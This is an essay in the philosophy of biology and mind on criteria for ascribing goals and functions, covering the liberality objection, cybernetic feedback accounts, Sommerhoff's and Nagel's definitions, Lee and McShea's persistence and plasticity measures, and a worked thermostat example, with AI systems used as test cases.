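# Ascribing goals to AI systems and the problem of ascribing them too freely

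## Functions, goals and the charge of ascribing too many

Teleology is the study of ends, meaning what things are for and what they are trying to bring about. The word comes from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal. Teleological explanations are common in ordinary talk and in biology. The heart beats in order to circulate the blood, and the swallow flies south in order to reach warmer country. Since the middle of the twentieth century, philosophers have tried to state what must be true of a thing for such an explanation to be correct, but they have repeatedly found that criteria meant for hearts and swallows also fit candle flames and leaking hoses. The same difficulty now arises when people ask whether AI systems have goals, because philosophers devised many of the available criteria for organisms.

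### Function, goal and agency

A function is what a part or trait is supposed to do. The heart's function is to pump blood. Noses are useful for holding up spectacles, but nobody thinks that is their function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), most theorists want an account of function to distinguish real functions from such accidental usefulness and to allow for malfunction. A heart too weak to pump still has the function of pumping, which is why we call it defective. The philosopher Robert Cummins is the well-known dissenter. He identified a part's function with its contribution to some capacity of the larger system, so on his account a heart that cannot circulate enough blood because of a hole in its inner wall lacks that function.

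A goal is an end state or outcome that the behaviour of a whole system aims at. When a bird flies to its nest, for example, its goal is to reach the nest. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, uses a stag's antlers to distinguish goals from functions. We can sensibly ask what the antlers are for, but not what their goal is, because only behaviours, activities and processes can have goals. When an animal's behaviour has a goal, we can generally attribute that goal to the animal as well. To say that the goal of a swallow's migration is to reach warmer climes is to say that this is the swallow's goal. Functions do not always transfer in this way. The function of a heart is to pump blood, but it would be odd to call this the function of the person whose heart it is.

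A single behaviour can have a goal that differs from its function. Freshwater plankton rise and sink during the day. Larry Wright, whose work in the 1970s shaped much of the later debate, held that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around the plankton roughly constant, which an experimenter can establish with artificial lamps. Its function, he held, is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha thinks Wright had the biology slightly wrong and that the benefit is more likely escape from predators. But he accepts half of Wright's conclusion, that the plankton respond to light and may benefit from something else that varies with it.

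Other philosophers link functions to goals. In *Teleology*, Tugby argues that a thing performs a function precisely when it contributes to a goal of some system. If so, anyone who wrongly credits a system with a goal will also wrongly credit its parts with functions.

An agent is a system that acts, rather than one in which things merely happen. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, uses the heart to show that having a function is not enough for agency, since the heart can perform its function well or badly but is not an agent. It is less settled whether having a goal is enough. Butlin holds that anything with a goal is an agent. Tugby does not think that scientists who offer functional explanations imply that every goal-directed system is a purposeful agent. So if thermostats were shown not to be agents, it would follow on Butlin's view that they have no goals, but on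 Tugby's view they might still have them.

Function, goal and agency all bring a standard of success and failure. Butlin calls these standards norms, in a broad sense that covers any non-arbitrary measure of better or worse performance. Butlin's contrast case is a glacier, which affects its surroundings by grinding down rock. It may reach the sea or melt in the valley, but it isn't supposed to do either, so a glacier that melts early hasn't failed at anything. A hotel owner in the valley might want it to last, but that standard would be the owner's. With a heart or a bird, the standard seems to come with the thing itself. A heart that stops has failed as a heart, whatever anyone wanted from it, and a bird that loses its way has failed to get where it was going.

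Norms are hard to fit into a scientific account of the world. Barandiaran and Rama point out in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness* that science is factual, and a fact about what a thing does does not by itself establish what would count as doing it well. A criterion for goals or functions in effect proposes which facts set that standard. Some philosophers look to the thing's history, others to its present organisation or how it responds to disturbance.

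Teleosemantics uses the same standard to explain meaning. It is a family of theories on which what an internal state represents depends on that state's function, and its attraction is that it makes sense of error. In an example from Fred Dretske, which Butlin retells, a bird finds that red pellets are good to eat and learns to peck whenever its visual system goes into the state that they produce. Later it pecks at a red bead. On a teleosemantic account, the state has the function of indicating pellets, because pellets are the reason learning connected it to pecking, and so the bird has made a mistake. If representation were only correlation, this would not count as a mistake, since the state occurs as reliably with red beads as with red pellets. Teleosemantics therefore depends on a good theory of function, and if that theory ascribes functions too freely, teleosemantics will ascribe meanings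 too freely as well. This is one reason why philosophers of mind care so much about malfunction. Not everyone in the philosophy of biology welcomes their interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Arno Wouters, who would like to liberate the study of biological function "from the yoke of the philosophy of mind".

### The liberality argument

The liberality problem is the fault of a criterion that ascribes goals or functions to things that plainly seem to have none. Critics press it with three claims that cannot all be true:

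1. Meeting criterion C is sufficient for having a goal.
2. This trivial thing meets C.
3. This thing has no goal.

The trivial thing meets C, but it seems obvious that it has no goal, so the critic concludes that C is not sufficient for having a goal. The same argument applies to functions.

Okasha reports an exchange in which a theory is charged with ascribing too many goals. The biologist Ernst Mayr held that a process is goal-directed when it has an endpoint and an evolved program guides it there. By a program he chiefly meant a set of instructions written in DNA. The philosopher Ernest Nagel replied that the knee reflex is as much the work of an evolved program as migration is, yet a leg that kicks when the doctor taps it does not seem to be pursuing anything. So guidance by a program is not enough to make a process goal-directed. The most famous counterexample of this kind is the leaking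 hose that Christopher Boorse used against Wright in 1976. In *Against Organizational Functions*, Garson (2017) uses arguments of the same form against a whole family of later theories.

Eight cases make a useful test set, since judgements about them run from nearly unanimous to openly disputed:

- A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from wherever one lets it go.
- A thermostat turns on the heating when the room gets cold.
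- A candle flame draws in the fuel and air that keep it burning.
- A leaking hose in a laboratory gives off a gas that knocks out anyone who tries to mend it, and so it goes on leaking.
- A bacterium swims towards places with more oxygen.
- An image classifier, such as the neural network AlexNet of 2012, assigns pictures to categories.
- A game-playing program, such as the DQN system of 2015, learns to play Atari games from the score.
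- A language-model agent is a language model working in a loop with tools, so that its outputs change what it receives next.

The argument needs only one good counterexample, but it depends heavily on the claim that the thing has no goal, which is usually supported only by seeming obvious. That support is convincing for the hose but much weaker for the thermostat. Okasha observes that Mayr and Nagel, who disagreed about nearly everything else here, both assumed that they already knew which processes were goal-directed, a few problem cases aside, and used this knowledge as the data for testing a theory. He gives reasons to doubt that assumption. The processes that theorists list vary widely, from the growth of an embryo to the writing of an article, and learning how one works teaches us nothing about the others. Psychologists have also found that people are prone from an early age to see purpose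 where there is none.

Tugby asks theorists to defer to such judgements only in part. A theory of function should preserve the ordinary use of the concept "at least roughly", which leaves room for a few surprises. Clark (2025), in *Why the Liberality Criterion Is Dysfunctional for Theories of Ecological Function*, goes further and criticises theorists in that field for their deference to the whole test, arguing that a description can improve our understanding of an ecosystem without cleanly separating functions from non-functions. That seems a reasonable position for an ecologist who already has a working model of the system, but it is less helpful to someone asking whether a system has a goal at all.

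People who ask whether a language-model agent has a goal usually want to know what to expect of it, for instance whether it will look for another route when the obvious one is blocked. If a marble in a bowl also meets the criterion for having a goal, then the answer "yes" gives them no reason to expect this. Existing theories do have this problem with machines. Dretske's theory of agency requires, roughly, that a system learn to respond to features of its surroundings through internal states that correlate with them. Butlin argues that AlexNet, which only labels pictures, satisfies this requirement. Machine-learning researchers routinely call some of their systems agents but not others. To find out whether this habit reflects a real difference, we need a criterion that some of the systems fail.

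### The opposite fault

A criterion can also be too narrow. If something clearly has a goal without meeting the criterion, then the criterion is not necessary for having a goal. Nagel made this objection to what he called the intentional view, on which the paradigm of goal-directedness is an intelligent agent with a mental representation of what it wants. He thought that a tadpole's development into a frog was genuinely goal-directed, and that nothing in the tadpole's genetic material usefully resembles a desire or a belief.

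The psychologist Anthony Dickinson's tests for goal-directed action in animals have drawn the same complaint. To pass the first, a rat that presses a lever for food must stop once the experimenter has made it dislike that food. A rat that keeps pressing is acting from habit. To pass the second, the rat must learn that the food now depends on a different action. Dickinson argues that rats pass both. Okasha still finds the causal learning test too strict, because an animal might act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to work out which of its actions brings which reward.

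A theory can ascribe goals too freely in some cases and too sparingly in others. Nagel objected that Mayr's program view counted the knee reflex as goal-directed. He also argued that Mayr's exclusion of merely automatic processes, if applied consistently, would rule out the workings of a clock, which Mayr wanted to include. For AI, a narrow criterion is as uninformative as a liberal one. If only the products of natural selection can have goals, then no computer program has any, and we know this without examining one.

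### Three replies

A defender of a criterion will first want to check that the trivial thing really meets it. If it does, defenders usually add a condition. Garson describes how theorists who ground functions in self-maintenance, the activity by which a system helps to keep itself in existence, have done this to exclude the hose. Gerhard Schlosser, for example, requires that the system be able to keep itself going by different means in different circumstances, whereas the hose can only leak. But the new condition may also exclude things that do have functions. A moth's protective colouring surely has a function, yet it hides the moth from predators in one simple way, hardly more complex than the hose's. Garson raises this worry and answers it on Schlosser's behalf, arguing that a moth that escapes being eaten goes on to find food and mates, so the colouring survives by many routes. This answer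 may well be fair, but it relies on effects far downstream of the colouring, and a critic can ask why the hose's downstream effects should not count too.

Another reply is to accept that the trivial thing has a goal after all. Tugby counts thermostats as arguably goal-directed and thinks that the water cycle might well be too. Garson, usually a critic of such ascriptions, does something similar with tumours. Like many others, he is willing to say that parts of a tumour have functions, and that a mechanism by which it resists immune therapy has a function for the tumour, though none for the patient. This sounds strange at first, but it explains much about the way tumours grow. Garson does not ascribe functions to everything that maintains itself, however, because he thinks that self-maintenance is the wrong sort of evidence for a function. Accepting an odd ascription looks most reasonable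 where there is some reason for it besides the criterion itself. Someone who accepts every case will never have to abandon a criterion, but their notion of goal will fit the swallow and the marble equally well, and they will need some further notion to tell the two apart.

The remaining reply makes the ascription of goals relative to an observer. Okasha takes seriously the idea that we project goals onto nature. A firefly's mating display and a tadpole's metamorphosis may have in common only that both strike us as something a conscious planner would do or design. On this view it is a mistake to ask whether the thermostat really has a goal, and the liberality argument no longer counts against a criterion, because there is no fact about goals for the criterion to get wrong. Some who hold this view want to remove talk of goals from science altogether, while others keep it as a useful heuristic.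 In Daniel Dennett's version, there is no sharp line between having beliefs and desires and behaving as if one had them, so the question is whether it helps to treat the system as a rational agent.

Some ascriptions can still be ruled out. *Portia* spiders make detours around obstacles to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way. Experiments show that they follow a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in their field of vision, although they look as if they had planned the route. Describing the spider as a planner would make its behaviour harder to understand, and on a view like Dennett's that is a good reason not to describe it that way. Okasha sees no reason to think that every ascription of goals to animals is a projection, given how much human behaviour comes from inner representations and how closely related we are to some of these animals. For the wider class of processes that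 Mayr and Nagel had in mind, he thinks the best hope for an objective notion of goal is an inner state that represents the endpoint and helps to bring it about. If these processes turn out to share no such state, he would give up the idea that they form a natural kind.

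## Persistence and plasticity as marks of a goal

In the 1940s and 1950s, several scientists and philosophers tried to define a goal by what a system does when something gets in its way, without asking whether anything inside the system represents the endpoint. A falcon hunting over a field, for example, heads for its prey from wherever it starts. If the prey runs or a tree blocks the path, the falcon changes course and continues the chase.

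On this approach, two properties of the falcon's behaviour are the marks of a goal. Plasticity is reaching the same end from many starting points or by many routes. Persistence is returning to a course toward an end after being pushed off it. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, the source of the falcon example, defines a disturbance as whatever would prevent the outcome if the system made no compensating change. A persistent system makes such changes, though only for disturbances within a certain range. A gust therefore doesn't test the falcon's persistence if the falcon would have reached its prey without adjusting. A boulder that sits in a valley for ten thousand years isn't persistent in this sense, because it is not on a course toward any end.

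A system that holds a state steady can also have these two properties. The human body keeps its temperature near 37°C in many climates, which is plasticity, and it compensates for a sudden drop in the outside temperature, which is persistence. According to the simplest form of what Ernest Nagel called the system-property theory, a system is directed at an outcome if and only if its behaviour is plastic and persistent with respect to that outcome.

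### Steering by error

The best-known early version came from wartime work on shooting down aircraft. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* describes how the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy plane would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but working on it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between the present state and some other state.

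In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow then used this idea to classify behaviour in general. They defined behaviour as any change in a thing with respect to its surroundings. Behaviour is active when the thing itself supplies the energy, so a thrown stone behaves only passively. Active behaviour is purposeful when we may interpret it as directed at a final condition in which the thing has a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo behaves purposefully, but a clock does not, because its hands are not moving towards a final condition, even though somebody built it for a purpose.

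They admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague, and offered negative feedback as a more precise notion. In negative feedback, the system's current distance from its goal, or margin of error, controls what it does next. For instance, a torpedo might home in on the sound of a ship. When the sound comes from the left, the rudder turns the torpedo left until the sound comes from straight ahead. Lee and McShea's *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (2020) adds a passing pod of whales, whose noise draws the torpedo off course. Once the whales have gone, the torpedo turns back towards the ship.

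Rosenblueth and his co-authors reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by feedback. They thought that teleology had fallen into disrepute because people took it to mean that a later event causes an earlier one. Feedback doesn't involve this, since the torpedo turns because of the sound reaching it now. They counted a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful but not teleological, because the strike is too fast for any signal from the frog to correct it on the way.

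Feedback does not guarantee success. If a machine corrects its errors too strongly, it overshoots in one direction, then by more in the other, until it misses the target altogether. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this with the movements of patients who have a disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills.

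A feedback account explains how a system corrects itself, but not how wide a range of conditions it can cope with. The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite argued, first in *Teleological Explanation* (1947) and then in *Scientific Explanation* (1953), that the distinguishing mark of a goal-directed system is its plasticity, meaning the range of circumstances in which it still reaches its end. *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* (Kodaj, 2023) builds on this account and gives the example of a hungry rat in a maze with food at the centre. If the rat finds the food from every entrance, we have good reason to say that it is after the food, but not if it finds the food from only one entrance and scratches its ear at all the others. We can apply this test without knowing how the rat finds its way.

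### Sommerhoff's and Nagel's definitions

Gerd Sommerhoff gave the idea a formal definition in *Analytical Biology* (1950). He called the relation he had in mind directive correlation. Wallenmaier (1973), in *An Explication of the Physiological Concept of Function*, sets out the definition, which involves four variables at three successive times:

- *CV*, at time *t*₀, is the "coenetic variable", an earlier condition that affects both the system's response and the circumstances which that response will meet.
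- *R*, at the later time *t*₁, is the response.
- *E*, also at *t*₁, is the set of circumstances that the response meets.
- *G*, at the still later time *t*₂, is the "focal condition", the outcome that counts as the goal.

Suppose that *CV* can take any of several values, and number them. When *CV* has value *i*, it produces response *R*ᵢ and circumstances *E*ᵢ. Then *R* is directively correlated with *E*, with respect to *G*, if two things are true:

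1. Any change of *CV* within its set of values changes both *R* and *E*.
2. *R*ᵢ together with *E*ⱼ leads to *G* when *i* = *j*, and does not lead to *G* otherwise.

Sweating is an example. Hot weather (*CV*) tends to heat the inside of the body (*E*) and also makes the person sweat more (*R*), and the internal temperature stays normal (*G*). Sweating as heavily on a cold day would chill the body. The requirement that such mismatched pairs fail is important because, if the body stayed at its normal temperature however much it sweated, matching the sweating to the weather would not help produce that temperature. The requirement that *CV* affect both *R* and *E* excludes luck, such as a person sweating from nerves on a day that happens to be hot.

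Nagel's account in *The Structure of Science* (1961) owes a heavy debt to Sommerhoff, which Nagel acknowledged. He described a system *S* by the state of its parts, using three variables *A*, *B* and *C*. The physical make-up of each part limits the values its variable can take. *S* is in a G-state when it has the feature we treat as its goal. *K*_A′ is the range of values of *A* for which the system can compensate, and *K*_B′ and *K*_C′ are the ranges from which the compensating values of *B* and *C* come. *S* is "directively organized" when, for each value in *K*_A′, exactly one pair of values from *K*_B′ and *K*_C′ keeps *S* in a G-state, and *S* moves to that pair. Nagel called the disturbing change a primary variation and the compensating change an adaptive variation.

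In a toy version that Wallenmaier uses, the variables *A*, *B* and *C* can each be 1, 2 or 3, and the system is in a G-state whenever all three are equal. Suppose they all start at 1 and *A* jumps to 3. The system has left its G-state, and to return to one while *A* stays at 3, it must bring *B* and *C* to 3 as well. Nagel also required the variables to be independent of one another, a condition meant to exclude things like the marble in the bowl.

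Neither definition restricts what *G* can be. It does not have to be good for the system, and nobody has to want it. If the right pattern of correlation leads to an outcome, that outcome is the goal.

Wallenmaier had two complaints about these definitions. They are deterministic, whereas a hormone in the bloodstream reaches its target only with high probability. They also don't allow for degrees, so a system that can cope with two values of a disturbance qualifies as fully as one that can cope with twenty-five. Nagel had partly anticipated the second complaint by suggesting that the size of *K*_A′ could measure the "degree of directive organization", but that measure assumes perfect compensation within the range. Wallenmaier's measure compares how much of the variation in the disturbance reaches the regulated quantity with and without the controller. If a quarter of it still gets through,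 the controller is 75% efficient.

### A thermostat worked through

An illustration with invented numbers makes these definitions easier to compare. A thermostat is set to 20°C. The room loses 100 watts of heat for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside, and the heater gives 3,000 watts when it is on. To hold the room at 20°C, the heater's average output must equal the heat lost, so it must run for a fraction of the time equal to

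100 × (20 − outside temperature) / 3,000.

| Outside | Heat lost with the room at 20°C | Heater runs | Room settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10°C | 1,000 W | one third of the time | 20°C |
| 0°C | 2,000 W | two thirds of the time | 20°C |
| −10°C | 3,000 W | all the time | 20°C |
| −20°C | 4,000 W | all the time | 10°C |

When it is −10°C outside, the heater is running at full power. It can keep the room at most 30 degrees warmer than the air outside, so at −20°C the room settles at 10°C. The heater also can't cool the room, so the thermostat holds 20°C only while the outside temperature is between −10°C and 20°C.

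The system shows plasticity by reaching the same temperature from different starting points. With freezing air outside, a room that starts at 5°C warms to 20°C, and a room that starts at 30°C cools to 20°C with the heater off. To see persistence, suppose someone opens a window and the room falls to 15°C before the window is shut. If it is 0°C outside, the room loses 1,500 watts while the heater supplies 3,000, so the room warms up again. If it is −10°C outside, the loss at 15°C is 2,500 watts. The room still warms, but more and more slowly, approaching 20°C without ever reaching it. The system's ability to recover therefore weakens gradually as it nears the limit of its range.

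In Sommerhoff's terms, the outside temperature is *CV*, the heat loss is *E*, the heater's running time is *R*, and a room at 20°C is *G*. He requires that mismatched pairs of heat loss and running time fail to produce *G*, and they do. A heater that ran for only a third of the time on a freezing day would leave the room at 10°C, and one that ran for two thirds of the time when it was 10°C outside would heat it to 30°C. In Nagel's terms, *K*_A′ is the range of heat losses from 0 to 3,000 watts, each with one matching running time. Doubling the heater's power would double this range and let the thermostat keep the room at 20°C in outside temperatures down to −40°C. By Nagel's measure, the system would then be more directively organised, although its goal would still be 20°C.

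A vacuum flask also keeps its contents at a fairly steady temperature, but by keeping disturbances out. Wallenmaier called this pseudo-self-regulation. Coffee that has gone cold in a flask does not warm up again, so the flask has no persistence with respect to the coffee's temperature.

### Lee and McShea's measurements

The biologists Lee and McShea postponed the search for a definition. They took systems that nearly everyone agrees are goal-directed and asked how persistent and how plastic each one is.

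For persistence, they divide a path into moves and count those that bring the system closer to its goal. Their measure is

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R).

*N* is the total number of moves and *G* is the number of good ones, unlike in Sommerhoff's notation. *R* is the probability that something moving at random in the same place would make a good move. Subtracting *R* removes the good moves expected by chance. Dividing by 1 − *R* scales the result so that a system that always moves closer scores 1 and one that does no better than chance scores 0. On an open line, where half of all random moves are good, the formula reduces to P = 2G/N − 1. Walls and edges change *R*. A bacterium at the rim of a dish has few directions to go except inwards, so it shouldn't get credit for moving that way.

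The formula has no term for disturbances. Lee and McShea reason that a disturbance only moves a system to a new position, so we can measure persistence as the tendency to move towards the goal from any position. This is convenient, but it departs from the earlier definition, because a runner on a clear track would score 1 without meeting an obstacle.

For plasticity, Lee and McShea do not ask whether the system reaches its goal, because in one or two dimensions even a random walker will get there eventually if nothing bars the way. They ask instead how much longer the path becomes as the starting point moves further off. They plot path length against starting distance, fit a straight line and call its slope *S*. Plasticity is then

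Q = 1/S.

A system that always goes straight to its goal has a slope of 1 and therefore a plasticity of 1. If every extra metre of starting distance adds two metres to the path, the plasticity is 0.5.

One score can be high while the other is low. A person who zigzags, with nearly every step bringing her very slightly closer to her goal, has high persistence and low plasticity. Someone who mostly moves at random, but occasionally dashes a long way straight toward the goal, has low persistence and high plasticity.

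Lee and McShea first applied the measures to the bacterium *E. coli*, using recordings from the Max Planck Institute for Terrestrial Microbiology. The bacteria swam in a narrow channel in which the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily towards one end. *E. coli* alternates between swimming straight and tumbling into a random new direction, and its straight runs are longer when the concentration is rising. Lee and McShea compared each bacterium's position every half second and counted a move up the gradient as good. In one typical stretch of the channel, 14,329 of 27,560 moves (52%) were good, which gives a persistence of 0.04. Most other stretches gave much the same value. Biologists regard *E. coli* as a standard example of goal-directed behaviour, yet it moved in the right direction only slightly more often than chance.

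Its plasticity was much higher. The chemical had no single point that the bacteria had to reach, so Lee and McShea drew a finishing line across the channel. With the line in one place, the slope was 1.40 and the plasticity 0.71, and with it further up the gradient, the slope was 1.99 and the plasticity 0.50. These plasticity scores may be somewhat too high, because they include only bacteria that crossed the line while the camera was following them, and bacteria that started far away and wandered were the least likely to do so. Lee and McShea acknowledge this selection but see no reason to expect it to bias the slope. I expect it to lower the slope, and so raise the plasticity score, because it removes long paths more often than short ones.

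The other subject was a person, who had to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate by touching the plate with one finger. The finger started at the centre of a 17-by-9 grid and moved along the grid lines, and Lee and McShea moved the heat source between runs. Over 40 runs, the subject began to feel the heat at an average of about four grid units, or roughly 10 centimetres, from the source. Within that distance, persistence was between 0.39 and 0.48. In the band between three and four units away, for example, 85 of 120 moves were good, compared with about 53 expected by chance. Further out, persistence was mostly between 0.09 and 0.26, though it fell below zero in two of the more distant bands, which together contained only 18 moves. The average at these greater distances was still above zero, partly because the subject could see the edges of the plate and tended to search areas not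 yet covered, which *R* does not account for.

The person's plasticity was only 0.18, because each extra unit of starting distance added 5.7 steps to the path. The increase was this large partly because Lee and McShea measured the starting distance in a straight line but the path in steps along the grid, so even the shortest route to a source lying diagonally would have been up to 1.4 times the starting distance. But most of the extra steps must have come from searching before the person could feel any heat.

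Lee and McShea warn against using these scores to compare people with bacteria, since the tasks were so different, but they draw two general conclusions. The first is that goal-directedness comes in degrees. The person's persistence changed with distance from the heat, which is reasonable evidence for this. The second is that goal-directedness has at least two partly independent components, since the bacteria scored low on persistence and high on plasticity, while the person did the reverse. The evidence for this is weaker, because the plasticity formula doesn't correct for the layout of the space, and the two layouts had little in common. The example of the zigzagging walker supports the second conclusion better than these measurements do.

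We cannot use the measures to find out whether something has a goal. The person using them must already know where the goal is, and Lee and McShea propose no score above which a system counts as goal-directed. They note that the measures can apply to movement through a range of temperatures as well as through space, and give thermostats as an example. The idealised thermostat above would score 1 on both measures within its range, because every change in the room's temperature is directly towards 20°C. The bacteria and the person scored far lower, so if the scores measured how clearly a thing has a goal, the thermostat would rank first of the three. The measures are more useful for comparing similar systems on the same task, such as a tired person with a rested one, or one generation of floor-sweeping robots with the next.

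### Goals without minds or history

None of the definitions above mentions beliefs, desires, designers or natural selection. Tugby describes the goal-directedness they define as a "here-and-now" property, which depends on how a system is organised at present. Natural selection may explain why the falcon hunts as it does, and an engineer's plans may explain why the thermostat is on the wall. But a thermostat that came together by accident in a scrapyard would hold a room at 20°C just as well, so on this theory it would have the same goal.

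A designer's intentions are not enough to give a machine a goal either. Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out in 1950 that someone might design a weapon that, contrary to their intentions, was organised so as to kill innocent people. Tugby adds that the theory should leave intentions out in principle, because it is meant to explain goals in terms that do not already involve them, and to intend something is already to have a goal. If we explained a thermostat's goal by its engineer's intention, we would still have to explain the engineer's goal.

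A theory that sets intentions aside needs some other way to settle which outcome is the goal. Israel Scheffler raised this problem about by-products in 1959. A rat that reaches its food from anywhere in the maze also touches the food with its snout each time, and it may always defecate afterwards, which raises the question of whether defecating is also its goal. Kodaj replies that we should try to separate the outcomes. If we prevent the rat from defecating and it still goes to the food and eats, then defecating was not the goal. Touching the food can count as part of the goal of eating it.

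Kodaj's test seems right to me, though it can have surprising results. Suppose a small lamp keeps the thermostat's sensor at 20°C, so the heater stays off and the room goes cold. By this test, the thermostat is directed at the temperature of its sensor, and at that of the room only as long as the two match. The person who installed it no doubt meant it to control the room's temperature, but the theory leaves out such intentions.

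Cases where a system fails to reach its goal are harder to deal with. When it is −20°C outside, the thermostat runs its heater all the time and the room stays at 10°C. A thermostat set to 25°C would do the same, so its behavior on such a day doesn't show which temperature is the goal. Scheffler's example was a cat crouching at a mousehole from which nothing comes out. The cat might be waiting for a mouse or for a bird, and the theory can't appeal to what the cat has in mind to decide between them, because it was supposed to explain goals without doing that. Scheffler also objected that people search for things that do not exist, such as the Holy Grail, which cannot be a source of feedback.

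The natural fix is to look at what the system would do in other circumstances. If a mouse had appeared, the cat would have gone after it, and if the night had been milder, the room would have settled at 20°C rather than 25°C. Kodaj builds this into his definition, which says that a thing has the goal of reaching a state when it has a plastic and persistent disposition to reach that state. A thing can have a disposition it never shows, just as a glass can be fragile and never break.

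But the condition has to specify which other circumstances count. If it is enough that the cat would catch a mouse if nothing prevented it, then nearly anything could have nearly any goal, because whatever goes wrong counts as something that prevented it. Tugby finds that the obvious ways of stating the condition either have counterexamples or become empty in this way. He points out that philosophers had the same problem when they tried to define fragility by what a glass would do if struck. Many eventually gave up and accepted dispositions as basic properties of things. Tugby thinks that philosophers of teleology should at least consider accepting goal-directedness as basic too, instead of trying to reduce it to patterns of movement.

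## Whether persistence and plasticity exclude simple physical equilibrium

Persistence and plasticity rule out some inanimate things. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, give the example of a thrown ball, which does not return to its old path after a gust deflects it. A marble in a bowl is harder to rule out. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, which is plasticity, and if someone pushes it back up it rolls down again, which is persistence. The simplest form of the system-property theory thus implies that the marble has the goal of reaching the bottom, which very few people believe.

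Bedau (1992), in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem, and contrasts a woodpecker hunting for grubs with a pendulum returning to rest. The problem arises for any system with a stable resting state. In a room at 20°C, hot coffee cools toward room temperature and iced coffee warms toward it. If someone reheats the coffee, it cools again. The thermostat in the previous section also brought a room to 20°C from above and below, so it isn't obvious why the thermostat should have a goal if the coffee has none.

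Lee and McShea's measures do not separate them. The coffee's temperature always moves towards 20°C, so it would score 1 for both persistence and plasticity, like the idealised thermostat. The marble would score worse, but for an irrelevant reason. It overshoots the bottom and spends about half its time moving away, which gives a persistence close to 0. If we filled the bowl with honey, the marble would creep straight down and its score would rise to 1.

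### Nagel's independence condition

To exclude the marble, Nagel required that the variables in a goal-directed system be independent, meaning that the laws of nature don't make the value of one at a given moment fix the values of the others at that moment. The variables do affect one another over time, since otherwise none could compensate for a change in another. For example, a heater comes on when a room gets cold, but the laws of physics allow it to be on or off at any room temperature, and only the thermostat's wiring connects the two.

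The marble has no such pair of variables. If it has mass *m* and sits at an angle θ from the bottom of a round bowl, the force pulling it back along the surface is *mg* sin θ, where *g* is the strength of gravity. The marble's position therefore determines the force. Similarly, coffee loses heat at a rate roughly proportional to the difference between its temperature and the room's, so the disturbance that heats the coffee also determines how fast it will cool.

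Babcock (2023), in *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, describes Nagel's condition as a requirement that a system have parts that can act independently. A torpedo has such parts, such as its jets, and a marble does not. This suggests testing a system by trying to change the correction without changing the disturbance.

| System | What the disturbance changes | What corrects it | Can we change the correction alone? |
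|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | its position | the pull of gravity along the slope | no |
| Cooling coffee | its temperature | the flow of heat to or from the room | no |
| Thermostat | the room's temperature | the heater | yes, by cutting a wire |
| Homing torpedo | its heading | the rudder | yes, by locking the rudder |

The condition works well on these four cases. It explains how the coffee and the thermostat can differ although both end at 20°C. It also fits the ordinary idea that a correction could have been wrong. Somebody could wire a torpedo backwards so that it turned away from every ship it detected, but rearranging a marble's parts couldn't make it roll uphill.

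The meaning of "independent" is less clear, however. A lid on the cup makes the coffee lose heat more slowly at the same temperature, and a shallower bowl pulls the marble back more weakly from the same distance. So perhaps every entry in the last column should be "yes". Nagel's defender will answer that a lid or a new bowl alters the system itself, but so does cutting a wire. As long as the wiring is intact, the temperature at the sensor controls the heater about as strictly as the marble's position controls the force on the marble. The defender has to explain why two variables linked by a wire are independent while two linked by the shape of a bowl are not.

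The best answer is probably that the heater has a state of its own. A complete description of the thermostat and its room at one moment must include whether the heater is on as well as the temperature. For the marble, position and velocity are enough, because its position determines the force on it. Requiring a separate state therefore distinguishes the thermostat from the marble, but it also excludes some heating cables. These contain a material that conducts less electricity as it warms, so they give off less heat in warm surroundings without any switch. The cable's temperature determines its output, much as the marble's position determines the force on it. Under this condition the thermostat has a goal and the cable does not, even where both keep a pipe from freezing equally well. That may be right, but it is surprising for a theory based only on behaviour.

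Nagel himself went further, concluding that it is at least an open question whether the distinction between goal-directed systems and others always has an objective basis in how systems are organised. Babcock quotes his remark that a simple pendulum is not goal-directed relative to Newton's mechanics and theory of gravitation, although it might well have counted as goal-directed before Newton. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* reproduces a passage in which Nagel adds that people once regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed too, because they thought each was going to its natural place.

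If independence means only that no *known* law connects the variables, then the pendulum stopped having a goal when Newton published his laws in 1687. Babcock has a good argument against this version of the condition. Suppose biologists discovered a law that predicted the movements of food-seeking microbes almost perfectly. The microbes would seem more mechanical to us, but their behaviour would not have changed, and we would have no reason to decide they had never been seeking food. The argument is weaker if independence depends on the separate states of a system's parts, because a law that predicted a bacterium's path exactly would still have to include what its sensors were registering and how its flagella were turning.

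### Field theory and teleology in non-living nature

Babcock thinks Nagel should have counted the marble as goal-directed. His reasons come from field theory, which the biologist Daniel McShea introduced in 2012 and has since developed with Babcock. On this theory, a thing behaves persistently and plastically because it is inside something larger that guides it. For example, a homing torpedo moves through the sound spreading from a ship. The torpedo is plastic because the sound reaches it wherever it starts, and persistent because the sound still reaches it after a current pushes it aside.

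Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, distinguish three levels. When a sea turtle returns to the beach where it hatched, the turtle is at the middle level, the earth's magnetic field is above it, and mechanisms such as its brain are below it. They consider the mechanisms crucial, but hold that only the field directs the turtle, since nothing else supplies information about the way to the beach. An experiment with dung beetles supports the general idea. A dung beetle rolls its ball of dung straight away from the pile before other beetles can steal it. Beetles became disoriented when researchers fitted them with shields that blocked their view of the night sky, while beetles that could see the Milky Way kept to a straight line. A description of the beetles' nerves and muscles alone would therefore leave out what they were steering by.

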